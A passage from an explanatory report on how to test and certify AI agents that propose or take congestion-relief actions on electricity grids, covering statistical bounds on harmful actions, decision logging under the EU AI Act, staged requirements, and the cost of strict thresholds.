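At five seconds each, 3,000 simulated cases take a little over four hours to run. If the agent takes no harmful action in any of them, the share of cases with a harmful action is probably below one in 1,000 in the simulator, though not necessarily on the real grid. Kok and colleagues also warn that simulator results may not hold on the real grid, but they still recommend simulation as a supplement because the correct answer is known and evaluators can create any situation they want.

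Targeted simulation lets evaluators concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose situations with a line already out of service make up 5% of congested cases, and the agent takes harmful actions only in those. If 150 simulated cases of this kind contain no harmful action, the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions in them is 2%. Across all congested cases, the bound is 5% of that, or one in 1,000. Random sampling would need 3,000 cases without a harmful action to give the same bound. The saving depends on the agent being safe in other situations, so evaluators must also test ordinary ones. They also need an estimate of how common the dangerous situations are, which should come from real records.

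Testing the agent and the simulation check separately can further reduce the number of cases needed. Evaluators already know from replay that probably fewer than 0.95% of the agent's proposals are harmful. If they then give the check 30 harmful proposals and it stops them all, it probably misses fewer than 10% of harmful proposals. Together, the two results suggest that fewer than 0.1% of the agent's proposals are harmful and would pass the check. This approach needs 530 cases instead of 3,000, but confidence in the combined figure is only about 90%.

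This calculation fails if the same error affects both the agent and the check, which often use the same forecast and grid model. If half of the agent's harmful proposals come from errors in the shared forecast or model, and the check misses all of these, the combined bound is about 0.5%, five times the target. The 30 test proposals must therefore include the kinds of error the agent really makes. Evaluators could collect such proposals from earlier versions of the agent and use later measurements to judge whether each one was harmful.

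Live operation is still necessary to find out whether the replay and the simulator resemble reality. If the combined evidence suggests a rate of one harmful action in 1,000 cases and the first 100 live cases contain two, the estimate was almost certainly too low, because at that rate the probability of two or more would be about 0.5%.

### Records that allow someone to reconstruct a decision

These counts are credible only if someone else can check them. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and major modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Providers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

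A six-month evaluation is too short for a congestion agent. It does not cover a full year of weather or let evaluators compare one summer with the next. Investigations of grid incidents can also take more than six months. ENTSO-E's report on the Balkan blackout of June 2024, for example, appeared in 2025.

The Act does not list what a grid agent has to record. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator would need at least:

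- the data the agent received, with the time each item arrived
- the versions of the agent, the grid model and the list of faults, with all settings
- the random seed, if the agent uses chance in its search, as GridOptions does when it samples weights
- the plans it considered and the results of the simulation check
- what the operator saw, chose and changed, and when
- the orders sent, the breakers' responses and the loadings afterwards

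Leaving one item out of the log can change the conclusion. In the earlier example of an out-of-date plan, the agent would look wrong if the log omitted the age of its data, although its proposal may have been correct until the nearby line failed.

A company can test its records before it needs them by having an engineer from outside the project pick logged decisions at random and try to reproduce the agent's proposal and the result of the check from the log alone. If 59 attempts all succeed, at least 95% of the decisions are probably reproducible, by the same calculation as for harmful actions.

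### Required results by stage

The table gives results that a company could require before each expansion of an agent's use. An agent can enter replay, the training simulator and shadow operation without these results, because those stages supply the early evidence and cannot harm the grid. "Law" marks an existing legal requirement. Requirements from the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, from December 2027. "Practice" marks something that a grid company or research team has already done, and "proposal" marks a suggestion based on the reasoning in this and earlier sections. The numbers in the proposals assume about 100 independent congested cases a year.

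| Result | Before advice on a small area | Before advice on a wider area | Before execution after approval | Before automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 breaches | Full N-1 check of every plan before display (practice) | Plans for neighbouring areas pass the check together (proposal) | Every intermediate switching state passes, with a new check before the first order (proposal) | Fault simulation continues at least every 15 minutes (law) |
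| Harmful actions | At most one in 500 replayed cases, and the check stops 30 of 30 test errors (proposal) | Same result in each new area (proposal) | None in 100 live cases (proposal) | None in 300 live cases, and none in 3,000 simulated cases for each type of action (proposal) |
| Missed remedies | Rate reported, without a limit (proposal) | At most five percentage points above the operators' rate (proposal) | Same limit, using live cases as well (proposal) | Safe response in every simulated case where the agent finds no remedy (proposal) |
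| Worst-case loading | Average of the worst 5% of days no higher than with operators' plans (proposal) | Plans tested with wind output 10% and 25% off forecast (practice) | No line above its temporary limit if an order fails midway (proposal) | Same limit with late or missing data (proposal) |
| Alarm errors | False and missed alarms both reported (proposal) | Alarms within a budget, such as 1.5 a day (practice) | Useful warning before 90% of simulated failures (proposal) | Safe response when no warning comes in time (proposal) |
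| Planted errors | No more bad decisions with the agent than without it (proposal) | Same result with new users and a high workload (proposal) | Same result with the approval screen (proposal) | Operators can stop the agent in a safe state (law) |
| Records | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months (law) | Outside engineer reproduces 59 of 59 decisions (proposal) | Approvals, orders and breaker positions also logged (proposal) | Logs kept for at least five years (proposal) |

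There is no limit on missed remedies at first because operators still make their own plans and are no worse off when the agent offers nothing. A limit matters once operators begin to rely on the agent. The budget of 1.5 alarms a day is an assumption from RTE's 2021 competition rather than a measured limit.

The planted-error results will be the least certain, because so few operators can take part. Companies could combine their trials, or repeat them each year and pool the results. Until then, a pass means only that the agent does not obviously make its users perform worse.

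Each requirement applies to one version of the agent, so an update calls for new tests wherever the two versions differ.

### The cost of strict thresholds

Strict thresholds also delay savings. EU grid companies spent €4.3 billion on remedial actions in 2024, so if better topology plans saved 7% of that, each year of delay would cost about €300 million. The 7% comes from the German replay and probably overstates what the agents would add, since operators already achieve some of it. Still, the delay is a serious objection to strict thresholds. A threshold that takes 30 years to test would effectively ban the agents, and human operators never had to handle 3,000 cases without a harmful action before they could start work.

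Most of the thresholds limit what an agent may do by itself, so operators can still use its good plans. In the table, advice on a small area requires no live cases, and an operator who carries out a good plan at that stage can save as much redispatch as an automatic agent would with the same plan. Waiting for automatic action forgoes only the additional savings from acting faster or more often. For operators, training and certification replace a long test, and colleagues can question a strange decision before it spreads.

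A company can also use its own costs to set the limit on the rate of harmful actions. Suppose an agent would take 1,000 actions a year and save €10 million more by acting automatically than by only advising operators. If one harmful action in 100 leads to a blackout costing €2 billion, each harmful action has an expected cost of €20 million. If one in 1,000 of the agent's actions is harmful, the expected damage is €20 million a year, twice the extra savings. The agent breaks even if one in 2,000 is harmful. For an agent that can only open one easily reversible coupler on a lightly loaded grid, the expected damage might be €20,000 per harmful action, so a rate of 1% would cost €200,000 a year over the same number of actions.

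The objection therefore applies most strongly to a single threshold for every kind of action. Companies could allow low-risk actions after a few hundred cases and keep the strictest tests for switching that could start a cascade. Kok and colleagues similarly suggest judging forecasts with cost functions, since missing real congestion can cost much more than a false alarm. The main weakness of any such calculation is that no company can precisely estimate the cost or probability of a blackout. If the true probability were one in 20 instead of one in 100, the break-even rate would fall to one in 10,000, so the company should also calculate the threshold using a pessimistic estimate.
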